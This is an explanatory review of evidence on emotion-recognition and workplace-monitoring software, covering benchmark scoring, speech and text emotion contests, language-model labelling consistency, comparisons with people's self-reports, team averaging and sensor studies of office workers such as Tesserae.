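Contests often score emotion labels with macro-F1, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). If a test contains 100 angry clips and a system labels 80 clips angry, 40 of them correctly, its precision for anger is 50% and its recall is 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.44. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) defines macro-F1 as the plain average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. On a collection with eight emotions where 45% of the clips are neutral, a program that called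 every clip neutral would be right 45% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be below 0.08.

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. If r is the ordinary correlation between the software's ratings and the human ones, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations (a measure of spread), and m₁ and m₂ are their averages, then

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

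The CCC is 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical. Software that rated every clip one point too high would have a correlation of 1, but its CCC would be only 0.67 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.

### Acted and natural speech

Many older benchmarks use actors. In RAVDESS, 24 professional actors speak set sentences in eight emotional states, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) warns that such recordings may lack the complexity and spontaneity of real speech. Listeners also agree more about the emotions of actors, who want them to be recognised, than about those of podcast guests, who may not want to show any. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) compares agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a collection of acted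 conversations, and 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast.

Scores on the older collections are hard to compare. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites a finding that 80.77% of papers using IEMOCAP report results that others cannot reproduce, mainly because the collection has no standard division into training and test clips. One team might test its system on voices that were in the training clips, while another might not.

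The organisers of a 2025 contest at Interspeech, a speech-technology conference, removed that difficulty by fixing the division and keeping the test labels secret. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) counts 93 participating teams. The test set had 400 MSP-Podcast clips for each of eight emotions. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) won the task of naming the emotion with *MEDUSA*, which combined 14 models and labelled 43% of the clips correctly, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a single system that scored just above 0.4 on macro-F1 but still beat over 95% of the submissions. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025)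 won the task of predicting the three scales with the system described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*.

The table shows the winning scores next to the agreement among human raters on the earlier release. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on numerical ratings, as Fleiss' kappa does for categories.

| What the software predicts | Winning score in 2025 | Agreement between human raters |
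|---|---|---|
| One of eight emotions | Macro-F1 of 0.43 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 |
| Arousal | CCC of 0.68 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 |
| Valence | CCC of 0.64 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 |
| Dominance | CCC of 0.50 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 |

The two columns measure different things, so the software's much higher figures can't be compared directly with the human ones. The agreement figures compare one rater with another, whereas the software predicts the average of at least five raters, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. If any two raters' arousal scores correlate at 0.27 and their errors are independent, then roughly speaking, one additional rater would correlate at about 0.42 with the average of five others, and a perfect estimate of what listeners in general would say would correlate at about 0.81. The winning system's 0.68 falls between these values. Software can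 therefore predict a panel's average better than an individual listener can without detecting anything about the speaker that the panel missed.

Conditions in the contest also differed from those in a call centre, and some differences helped the software. The organisers left out the 19% of the training material on which raters had not agreed. Real calls include such material, and the software would normally label it like any other. The eight emotions included disgust but not frustration, which call-centre managers presumably care about more.

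Because the test used equal numbers of clips for each emotion, its scores can overstate how reliable a label for a rare emotion would be at work. Suppose a system recognises 43% of angry clips, the winner's average across emotions, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other labels. If only 5% of the clips in a call centre are angry, raters would agree with about 22% of the system's "angry" labels. Developers can make the system more cautious about labelling rare emotions, but it will then miss more of the anger.

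Teams scored higher on their own tests than on the organisers' test. The winning system reached a macro-F1 of 0.47 on clips its developers had held back and 0.43 on the official test clips. That drop is modest, but both sets of clips came from the same corpus of podcasts. The drop could well be larger when moving from podcasts to telephone calls.

Both winning systems used the speakers' words as well as the sound of their voices. In trials by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, adding a text model to a speech model raised the CCC for valence from 0.70 to 0.73 and for arousal from 0.65 to 0.67. The contest scores therefore measure how well systems perform with both words and sound, and a vendor who analyses only pitch and tempo should not cite them as evidence for its product.

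### Text and language models

Raters rarely all agreed on the emotion in a message in GoEmotions, a dataset of short Reddit comments. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, calculate that all raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and that no two raters shared a label for 6.3%. Colleagues reading a long email thread might agree more often, because they have more text to go on and know the writers.

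The team gave 2,000 of these comments to four language models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, and the team compared how often it chose each emotion with the share of human raters who chose it. The correlation was highest for gratitude (0.63 to 0.76) and love (0.51 to 0.66), which people tend to express with the words "thank" and "love". It was much lower for approval (0.10 to 0.15) and nervousness (0.06 to 0.13), which readers usually have to infer from the situation.

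Inoshita and colleagues advise against using a model without human checks for any emotion on which this correlation is below 0.3. GPT-5.4-mini falls below that threshold on 16 of the 28 categories, including annoyance, disappointment, disapproval and nervousness, the states a manager is most likely to ask about. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B also all chose disapproval more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. An employer who used one of them on staff messages might conclude that staff were more critical than they are.

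All four models are small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they had no examples to learn from. The sample also overrepresented comments on which raters had completely agreed or completely disagreed. A larger model might do much better on emotions that depend on context. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on similar labelled texts, not larger models, because a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions came closest to the human answers. Their evidence for the value of such training is good, but testing four small models is not enough to show that larger ones wouldn't close the gap.

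The same study used EmoBank, a collection of 10,062 English sentences rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only from 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. In speech, the contest winner did best on arousal. This fits the common-sense view that listeners judge whether someone is pleased from their words and how worked up they are from their voice.

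EmoBank also shows that a label can differ greatly from what the writer felt. The prompt, which followed the original instructions to human raters, asked how the sentence made the reader feel. If a resignation letter delighted a reader who disliked the sender, a high valence rating would be correct.

### What a single label leaves out

Some researchers think that benchmarks should keep the raters' disagreement instead of using only the majority's label. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) summarises the argument that a single label discards information about how people perceive an emotion. If half the raters hear a remark as a joke and half as an insult, a single label hides the fact that it could be either.

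The contest results support this argument. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on all the raters' votes, and when they replaced the votes with single labels, macro-F1 fell by about 8% on average across four of their models. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that including clips marked "other" or "no agreement" in the training data improved predictions on the three scales. Disagreement between raters is evidently not just carelessness, because random errors would not have helped.

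Disagreement among raters is also common. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measures the spread of votes on a scale from 0, where all raters agree, to 1, where votes are split evenly among all the categories. Between 26% and 34% of the clips in two MSP-Podcast test sets scored above 0.6. Five votes score roughly 0.6 when two raters choose the same category and the other three each choose a different one.

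A language model would be safer to use if it became less certain whenever people disagreed. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether a model's 40 answers to a comment varied more when human raters disagreed about it. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models and 0.47 for the model trained on GoEmotions. They also measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the human one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The language models scored 0.45 to 0.59, and the model trained on GoEmotions scored 0.30.

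Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a second small panel of raters would not match the first exactly either. But the language models also did worse than the trained model on comments on which all the raters agreed, with distances of 0.31 to 0.56 against 0.10. Statistical corrections reduced the overall distance by up to 14%, but every language model was still well behind. So even if a model keeps giving the same answer about a message, a manager can't assume that the message is clear.

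### Whether a model gives the same score twice

Simpler software usually gives the same recording the same score each time, but language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores may vary. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (2026), by Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska of the telecoms company Orange, tested three models that accept audio: GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers divided 15 real call-centre conversations in Polish into 552 segments that averaged less than six seconds. Each model received the audio with an accurate transcript and scored every segment four times on a long list of metrics, including emotion, engagement, intention and thinking style.

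The team used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between segments rather than between runs. They called a value of 0.90 or more excellent. Only 31 of 213 metrics, or about 15%, reached that level in all three models. Emotion was among the weakest areas for the Gemini models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 60 emotion-related metrics averaged 0.45, and only four were excellent. Nearly all of that model's engagement metrics were excellent, but these can include simple measures such as the length of an utterance.

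Gemini 2.5 Flash scored engagement more consistently than its predecessor, but several metrics of personal style less consistently. Models that were each consistent did not necessarily agree with one another. Of the 31 metrics with excellent consistency in every model, only nine had nearly identical values in all three pairs of models. An agent's scores could therefore change when an employer switched models, even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

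Averaging the four runs raised the number of excellent metrics from 31 to 89, but only 19 of these had nearly identical values across models. Averaging is practical for a monthly report but less so during a live call. It also removes only random error. If a model consistently mistakes a regional accent for irritation, averaging a hundred runs will not correct the mistake.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for some uses. A few seconds of speech often contain little emotion, and the intraclass correlation is low when segments hardly differ, even if the scores change only slightly between runs. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures ten times, with intraclass correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. However, a model's training data usually includes a great deal about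 public figures, while a caller has to be rated from the recording alone.

### Forecasting the next emotion

A system that predicted a customer's rising frustration would let a supervisor step in before the call went wrong. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) tested whether models could forecast a speaker's next valence, arousal and dominance in the acted IEMOCAP conversations. It compared the models with a simple rule that assumes speakers will feel the same as when they last spoke.

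The rule reached an average CCC of 0.625, and the best model trained to forecast directly reached 0.140. The rule had an advantage because it used the human label for the speaker's previous turn, while the models had only the words and sound. When the researchers gave a model that label too, it scored 0.629, barely better than the rule. When they replaced the human label with a software estimate, the rule's score fell to 0.071.

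A live call has no panel of raters to label each turn, so the lower figures are closer to what an employer could expect from these methods. The models did slightly better at predicting that a large change was coming, though not its direction. Their best score on that task was 0.305, compared with 0.237 for random guessing. Wen and colleagues used small models that could run on a laptop, and they acknowledge that larger models with fuller training might close the gap.

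### Emotional intelligence tests

Language models do much better on written tests of emotional knowledge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models that are now outdated, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of ChatGPT. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. Each model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average.

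In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which of joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness Alfonso most likely feels. Other questions ask how best to handle a situation, such as a colleague who bursts into tears after losing his job. Experts decided the correct answers for one test, and those for the other tests come largely from theories of emotion or conflict management.

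Memorisation could explain some of the advantage, since the full question lists for several of the tests are available online. Schlegel and colleagues partly addressed this by asking ChatGPT-4 to write new questions. In studies with 467 people, the new tests were about as difficult as the originals. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close copies of any original. The models therefore seem to have general knowledge about which situations lead to which emotions, not just memorised answers.

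Applying that knowledge to a real employee is a different task. The question about Alfonso includes the relevant event and the fact that the supervisor was unpleasant. A manager who pastes in three curt emails may not know what happened that morning, and the model has even less information. Some questions also describe the character's heartbeat, thoughts and wishes, which no employer can see in a message.

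The test questions are also about what a person would typically feel. Alfonso is fictional, but a real employee in his position might have got used to the supervisor and dread the replacement. A model that always gives the typical answer can score very well on such a test, yet it will be wrong about every employee who reacts differently, and those may be the employees a manager wants to know about. One of the tests in the study, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, has a part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues used only its parts on managing emotions.

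### From the observer's label to the speaker's feeling

A hypothetical example shows how much evidence a good benchmark score could provide about what people feel. Suppose a model's anger ratings for a set of calls correlate at 0.8 with observers' ratings, which would be an excellent result, and the observers' ratings correlate at 0.4 with the agents' own reports.

If the model uses only what the observers see, its ratings add no information about the agents' reports beyond the observers' ratings. Its correlation with the agents' reports is then the product of the two correlations, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Squaring this gives the share of variance explained, so the model would account for about a tenth of the variation in what agents say they felt. As in the earlier example of stress scores, it would put an agent in the correct half of the group about 60% of the time.

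That assumption may be wrong in either direction. The model might detect a strain in the voice that listeners miss, or have access to months of earlier calls. It might also have learned mainly the observers' mistakes, for example if they hear anger more readily in some accents than in others. Without the assumption, the correlation can lie anywhere in the range

0.8 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.4²))

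which runs from −0.23 to 0.87. At one end, the model would be slightly worse than useless, and at the other it would be better than the observers who taught it. No amount of further testing against observers can narrow this range much, because even a model that matched them perfectly would only reach their own 0.4. Researchers who want to know where a system falls have to ask the agents.

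## Field comparisons with what people say they feel

Researchers mostly measure how people feel in daily life with experience sampling, in which participants answer a few short questions on their phones several times a day. They can then compare these answers with software's estimates based on what the same people said or wrote at about the same time. Most of the evidence comes from students and volunteers rather than employees, and the results depend a great deal on how the software uses the words.

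### Counting emotion words

The simplest method counts words from a list. Psychologists usually use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with lists of positive words, negative words and words for anger, anxiety and sadness. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested this method on Facebook posts in four experience-sampling studies of young adults. Participants' reports of how they felt neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotion words in their posts. Judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

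Kross and colleagues also simulated the effect of adding more observations. Statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. A company with millions of messages could therefore find a highly significant link between words and mood that is the reverse of the predicted one.

Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, report that the Facebook study had 311 participants. They examined the same question in everyday speech. Students at Washington University in St. Louis wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day, they also reported how much positive and negative emotion they had felt during a particular hour. The main analysis covered 185 students and 1,579 reports, with each report matched to an average of 177 transcribed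 words from the surrounding three hours. Up to six research assistants also listened to the recordings from each hour and rated how the student seemed to feel.

| What the researchers compared with the students' reports | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words, same student at different times | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Listeners' ratings, same student at different times | 0.37 | 0.16 |
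| Emotion words, averages of different students | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Listeners' ratings, averages of different students | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The figures for the same student are standardised regression coefficients, which can be read much like correlations. None of those for emotion words differs reliably from zero, and the results hardly changed when the researchers tried other ways of selecting and matching the data. The listeners did better, though only modestly for negative emotion, which an employer would probably most want to detect.

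One reason for the failure is that a word such as "great" may have nothing to do with joy, as in "a great disaster". An earlier test cited in *The Language of Well-Being* found that about 30% of 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words did not convey the emotion they were meant to indicate. Much everyday talk is also practical, such as ordering food or arranging to meet, and people can convey a feeling by tone instead of naming it.

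How much students talked indicated how they said they felt better than any list of emotion words did. Students spoke more when they felt better than usual (0.20), and talk about mathematics was associated with less positive emotion. These clues reflect what people are doing, so they may not hold in other settings. For example, an office worker who says little all afternoon may be doing work that requires concentration.

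Word counts do match what people say they feel in some settings. In *The words of our inner worlds*, participants described episodes of mind-wandering and dreams and rated how positive and negative each one was. The emotion words in their descriptions tracked these ratings, both across people and across one person's episodes. However, the participants were describing an inner experience for researchers, which few people do in routine work emails.

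### A language model and its users' own ratings

A language model can match people's own ratings much more closely than word counts can, at least for pleasantness. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults in the United States an emotional-support app for two weeks. The app used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 1,093 sessions, participants described something that had happened and rated their valence (pleasantness), arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. They gave these ratings before the app revealed anything about its estimate, so the estimate could not sway them.

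| Scale | Correlation with the person's own rating | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.7 |

By the rule of thumb used earlier, a correlation of 0.67 for valence corresponds to about 73% of sessions in the correct half, and 0.24 for arousal corresponds to about 58%. The correlations for a word list were only 0.32 for valence and 0.02 for arousal. Without the researchers' theory-based instructions, the same language model still reached 0.64 for valence, so most of the improvement over the word list came from the model itself.

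Arousal matters because anxiety and dejection are both unpleasant and differ mainly in how activated the person is. The app converted speech to text and discarded the tone of voice, which may partly explain the weakness. Eight of the 19 participants described cases in which it recognised the general feeling but misjudged its strength. One objected, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." A manager who saw only the app's estimate might treat a grumble as a serious grievance.

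Participants nevertheless rated how well the app understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average. These ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the app's errors (correlations between −0.01 and 0.10), so testimonials from satisfied users are poor evidence that a product estimates emotion accurately.

The app also had advantages that workplace software normally lacks. Users told it about the event because they wanted support. They had answered seven questions about their lives and habits and rated an example event to calibrate its estimates. The app also kept notes on its earlier errors and the corrections. Even so, one participant softened her wording to stop the app exaggerating her feelings, and another learned to state her emotions more explicitly. Employees who know that software is analysing their messages have stronger reasons to adjust what they write.

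### Differences between people and changes within them

Quan and colleagues calculated their correlations over all sessions together. A system can produce such a correlation by telling cheerful people from gloomy ones, by telling one person's good days from their bad days, or by doing both. A system that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

In an invented example, software counts negative words per thousand in three workers' messages, and the workers rate their own stress from 1 to 10.

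| Worker | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 word, stress 2 | 2 words, stress 3 | 3 words, stress 2 |
| Ben | 4 words, stress 5 | 5 words, stress 6 | 6 words, stress 5 |
| Chloe | 7 words, stress 8 | 8 words, stress 9 | 9 words, stress 8 |

The correlation between the workers' averages is 1. Across all nine pairs of numbers it is 0.93, which looks impressive. But within each worker it is zero, because everyone's word count rises steadily from Monday to Wednesday while their stress goes up and comes back down. The software correctly identifies Chloe as the most stressed of the three, but an alert that went off whenever somebody's count rose would be useless.

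Something similar may happen with real emotion words. *The Language of Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis of more than 4,300 people in which those who used more negative emotion words in laboratory tasks also reported more depression. In the students' everyday speech, however, the same kind of count did not track changes in how an individual felt. For positive emotion, by contrast, the listeners were better at recognising when a student felt happier than usual than at ranking the students by happiness, perhaps because two equally happy students might rate themselves 3 and 4 out of 5.

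A rough calculation suggests that the support app could track changes in a person's valence. About 80% of the variation in the students' reported emotions was within students over time, and about 20% was between students. If the app's users were similar, a program that used only each user's average mood could reach a correlation of at most √0.2, or about 0.45. The app's correlation for valence, 0.67, is well above that limit, so the app must have detected some changes within people. Its correlation for arousal, 0.24, is below the limit and could come entirely from differences between users.

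Employers need to know which ability they are buying. A tool has to distinguish between people to find chronically unhappy staff, but it has to detect changes within a person to spot the week when somebody starts to struggle.

### Faces in the office

Comparisons with employees' own reports are rarer. Kaur and colleagues used these reports as the reference standard in "I Didn't Know I Looked Angry", their 2022 study of observed and reported emotion at work. The title refers to the problem that people can look angry to a camera or a colleague without knowing it.

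*WELD* (Xiao Sun, 2025) contains 733,780 facial-expression records from 49 employees of a Chinese technology company, collected over 30 months with four ceiling cameras. A commercial classifier gave each face a probability for each of seven expressions, including neutral. Nobody asked the employees how they felt at the time. The only direct check was against two trained coders who labelled 1,000 frames, and the software agreed with them on 88.2%. Like the benchmark scores, this figure measures agreement about how faces look.

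Some group patterns are plausible. For example, expressions were more pleasant at weekends, as people's moods are in surveys. But the classifier gave "angry" an average probability of 0.194, about four times the share of angry faces in two standard image collections. Individual averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.36, and employees with high averages tended to have downturned mouths or thicker brows. Sun attributes this to the classifier being calibrated on Western faces, although the paper elsewhere describes the same classifier as fine-tuned on Asian ones. Either way, the software apparently gave some employees high anger scores all year because of the shape of their faces.

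The suggested remedy is to compare each employee with their own average over the first 30 days. This should remove much of the effect of face shape, but it also removes any real difference between a contented employee and one who was already miserable in the first month. It also would not correct for changes in the software. An upgrade accounted for 7.6% of the variation in daily valence, more than twice as much as the day of the week did.

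The upgrade also shows why the missing self-reports matter. Average valence shifted abruptly on 2 June 2023, and Sun attributes the shift to the new software. But the gap in the data that marks the upgrade began five weeks later, on 8 July. The software may have changed before the gap, or something that happened in the team may have caused the shift. A few weeks of employees' own mood ratings would have helped to show which explanation was right.

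### When the self-report is wrong

Vendors can fairly object that people's reports of their own feelings are unreliable. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists several familiar problems. People misremember how they felt, give answers that make them look good, and get tired of frequent questions. Answering can also change the feeling itself.

Random errors in self-reports lower the measured correlation by an amount that can be calculated. If the software's score has no random error, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the self-report's reliability. The students' reports of changes in positive emotion had a reliability of 0.84, so a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.50 × √0.84, or 0.46. Random error in the answers can't reduce a strong correlation to the zero found for emotion words, and the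 listeners' ratings show that the students' answers contained something other people could detect.

Consistent misreporting is harder to deal with. Someone who always answers "fine" scores as perfectly reliable, even if the answer is false. Software can also agree closely with a survey when both are wrong, because employees who expect management to see their messages and their survey answers may make both cheerful.

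The software may also influence what people say they feel. Singh and colleagues mention Mirror Hearts, a tool that offers users an AI-generated outside perspective while they report their emotions. The research on it compares the emotions that AI recognises with those that people report, so it too uses self-report as the standard. An outside perspective may help someone notice a feeling, but if people see the software's estimate before they answer, their answers are no longer an independent check on it.

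When two measures disagree and neither can be assumed correct, at least one is wrong, and a third measure can help identify which. In the study of students' speech, listeners' judgements agreed with the students' own reports considerably better than counts of emotion words agreed with either, so the word counts are the most likely to be wrong. Evidence from diaries, colleagues or later events could strengthen or overturn such a conclusion.

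Problems with self-reports are not evidence that the software is right. A vendor who rejects self-reports still needs other evidence that the workers its software labels "stressed" are stressed. Without it, the vendor can claim only that the score measures how a message comes across, which doesn't justify an employer telling a worker what she feels.

### Averaging over a team

Vendors of employee-listening software may reply that errors about individuals hardly matter, because managers only see team scores. Averaging does reduce errors that are random and independent from person to person. Averaging over n people divides the typical error by √n, which is about seven for a team of 50.

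As with repeated runs of a language model, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the scores share. If b is the shared bias and s is the typical random error for one person, the typical error of the team's score is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose the software reads a team's blunt style as anger and scores everyone 10 points too high, with a random error of 14 points per person. The typical error is then about 17 points for one person's score and about 10 points for the average score of a group, whether it has 50 people or 5,000.

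A shared bias does little harm if it is the same for every team in every month, because comparisons between teams remain valid. But the bias may differ between teams, because engineers and salespeople write differently and teams may work in different languages. The WELD upgrade shows that the bias can also change over time, which may make a whole department seem to become unhappier overnight.

Even the sevenfold reduction requires the software's errors for different colleagues to be independent. Members of a team discuss the same failures and pick up one another's expressions, so the software will often misread them in the same way. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, averaging over 50 people reduces the typical error about threefold.

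Averaging helps even less when a few people supply most of the data. Three of the 49 people in WELD supplied 52.2% of the records. Even if each person's errors were independent of everyone else's, an average over all the records would cancel them no better than an equally weighted average of about ten people. A company has the same problem if it averages over messages instead of people, because the employees who write the most messages count the most.

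Team scores therefore need their own test, against the average of what team members report. The World Happiness Report (2022) describes two such tests for whole populations, which compared emotion in British and Austrian social media posts with survey answers. Agreement for a country would not show that the method works for a department of 30, but a company could run the same comparison with anonymous questionnaires. It would then already know how its teams felt that month, so the software would be useful mainly between surveys.

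Averages for smaller teams give managers more specific information but also expose individuals. If a team of eight averages 60 points and the remaining seven average 65 after one person leaves, a manager can calculate that the person who left scored 25, provided the others' scores stayed the same. If the average of a five-person team drops in the week that one member files a complaint, the manager will probably guess whose score fell. Software usually scores individual messages or faces before averaging them, so the individual estimates may remain in the system even if the dashboard hides them.

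## Sensor and activity-log studies of office workers

Some software infers stress or engagement from activity logs, which record how people use their computers. Researchers have tested such inferences on office workers for weeks or months at a time, often adding data from wristbands and phone sensors. Most checked the inferences against the workers' answers to questionnaires.

### What software can calculate from a log

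A computer can record the time of every key press and, many times a second, the position of the mouse. Software summarises these records as numbers called features, such as the average pause between two key presses. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021) lists 17 features for the mouse alone, including its speed, its acceleration and how far it strays from a straight line to the target. Calendars and message times add information about the working day.

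| Feature | How software calculates it | Why stress or engagement might change it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing rhythm | Pauses between keys, time each key stays down, corrections | Tension and distraction make typing less even | A new keyboard, a second language |
| Mouse movement | Speed, acceleration, detours | Stress tightens muscles and disturbs fine control | The task, the screen, the mouse itself |
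| Application switching | Changes of active window per hour | Stressed people lose concentration, absorbed people keep to one task | A job that needs several programs |
| Meeting load | Hours of meetings in the calendar | Meetings leave less time for other work | Seniority, meetings that people skip |
| After-hours messages | Messages sent outside set hours | Overloaded people work late, and so do devoted ones | Time zones, childcare |

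Designers assume that uneven typing is an effect of stress, but that a calendar full of meetings is a cause of it. A tool that relies on meeting load therefore estimates working conditions, and it gives the same score to a manager who enjoys the meetings and one who dreads them. An employer who wants to cut meetings may still find the score useful.

The case for detecting stress from mouse movements is more physiological. Freihaut and colleagues cite evidence that stress impairs working memory and attention, which people need to plan a movement, and a theory that stress also adds random variation to muscle control. They thought it premature to predict which features of mouse movement would change, so they searched for any that did.

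### Engagement as a questionnaire and as a count

Psychologists usually define work engagement as a positive and fairly lasting state of mind with three parts: vigour (energy and persistence), dedication (finding the work meaningful) and absorption (being so engrossed that time seems to pass quickly). The best-known measure, the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, asks workers how often they have such experiences, from "never" to "always". Its usual versions have 17 or nine questions, and the score is the average of the answers.

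A product that calculates engagement from a log can only count actions, such as messages sent, meetings attended or hours of activity. These counts may even be lower for workers who are more absorbed in their work. A programmer engrossed in one problem for four hours sends no messages and attends no meetings, while a bored colleague may chat all morning.

A vendor could test its count by asking staff to complete the questionnaire and correlating the count with their scores. Bodily sensors would need the same test. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which physiological measures of learners' engagement did not always match how engaged the learners felt.

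### The Tesserae project

*The Tesserae Project* (Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most ambitious test on office workers. The study enrolled 757 American information workers, such as engineers, consultants and managers, and followed them for a year. Its main outcomes included job performance, personality and wellbeing, but not work engagement. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded the study.

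Participants wore a Garmin fitness band that recorded heart rate, sleep and steps. A phone app logged their location, movement and phone use. Four Bluetooth beacons (one at home, one in the office and two that participants carried) showed when they were at their desks and how often they took breaks. Participants on Facebook also had to give the researchers access to their accounts. The main analysis used much information that ordinary office software lacks, but no keystrokes or mouse movements.

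In *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (2020), Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues started with 927 features and used data from 554 participants to predict 19 questionnaire and test scores. The MITRE Corporation, an outside organisation, then checked 14 of the predictions on participants whose data the team had not seen while developing its models.

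The results are in Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.30 means that the software ranks 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| What the software predicted | Who checked it | Tau | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of core job tasks | Project team | 0.30 | 65% |
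| Voluntary helpfulness at work | Project team | 0.22 | 61% |
| Physical activity | MITRE | 0.37 | 69% |
| Alcohol use | MITRE | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sleep quality | MITRE | 0.20 | 60% |
| Extraversion | MITRE | 0.19 | 60% |
| Usual positive emotion | MITRE | 0.16 | 58% |
| Anxiety | MITRE | 0.14 | 57% |
| Usual negative emotion | MITRE | 0.01 | 51% |
| Neuroticism | MITRE | 0.00 | 50% |

The sensors worked best for physical habits, which a wristband and a phone can measure fairly directly. They could not rank people by neuroticism or by how often they felt bad, the traits most relevant to a wellbeing programme.

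The job performance results are weaker than they look. Participants rated their own performance, so the software was predicting what people say about their work, and MITRE did not check these predictions. Personality questionnaires and cognitive ability tests predicted the ratings almost as well, with taus of 0.28 and 0.29 on the two measures of core tasks, so a year-long sensor project improved on a short set of tests by at most 0.02.

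Robles-Granda and colleagues also report that their system roughly halved the prediction error compared with giving everyone the average score. For neuroticism, the error fell from 26.0% to 12.6%. This is hard to reconcile with MITRE's check, because predictions with no correlation to the true scores should not beat the average. The error formula has two common versions, one of which gives values twice as large as the other, so the halving might come from using a different version for each set of figures.

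D'Mello and Booth (2023), two researchers from the programme, report in *Affect Detection from Wearables in the "Real" Wild* that IARPA set a target correlation of 0.5 for stable traits. Tesserae averaged 0.14 across 14 traits, and a second project, TILES, averaged 0.10 with ten weeks of data from 212 hospital workers. A third team had similar results. Tesserae's 0.14 equals the average of MITRE's taus, so the ordinary correlation may have been closer to 0.22, still less than half the target.

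Predictions of how people felt on a particular day were worse. IARPA wanted the software to explain 25% of the variation in daily reports. It explained 1% of the variation in stress in Tesserae and 3% in TILES. It explained at most 1% of the variation in anxiety, positive emotion and negative emotion.

D'Mello and Booth suggest several reasons besides the sensors. Participants answered only one short survey a day, in Tesserae typically about two hours after it arrived, whereas the sensors took readings about once a second. Participants reported considerable stress only 5% of the time, so the models had few examples to learn from. The schedule was also tight, and D'Mello and Booth acknowledge that better teams might have succeeded. But the software had to make a prediction for everyone, including people who had not worn their wristbands, and an employer's software would have to do the same.

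### Predicting a stressful day

Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables*, examined stress in the Tesserae data more closely. They used 28,226 daily reports from 597 participants, who rated their current stress from 1 to 5 over about eight weeks. Their models used 488 features and were tested only on people left out of the training data.

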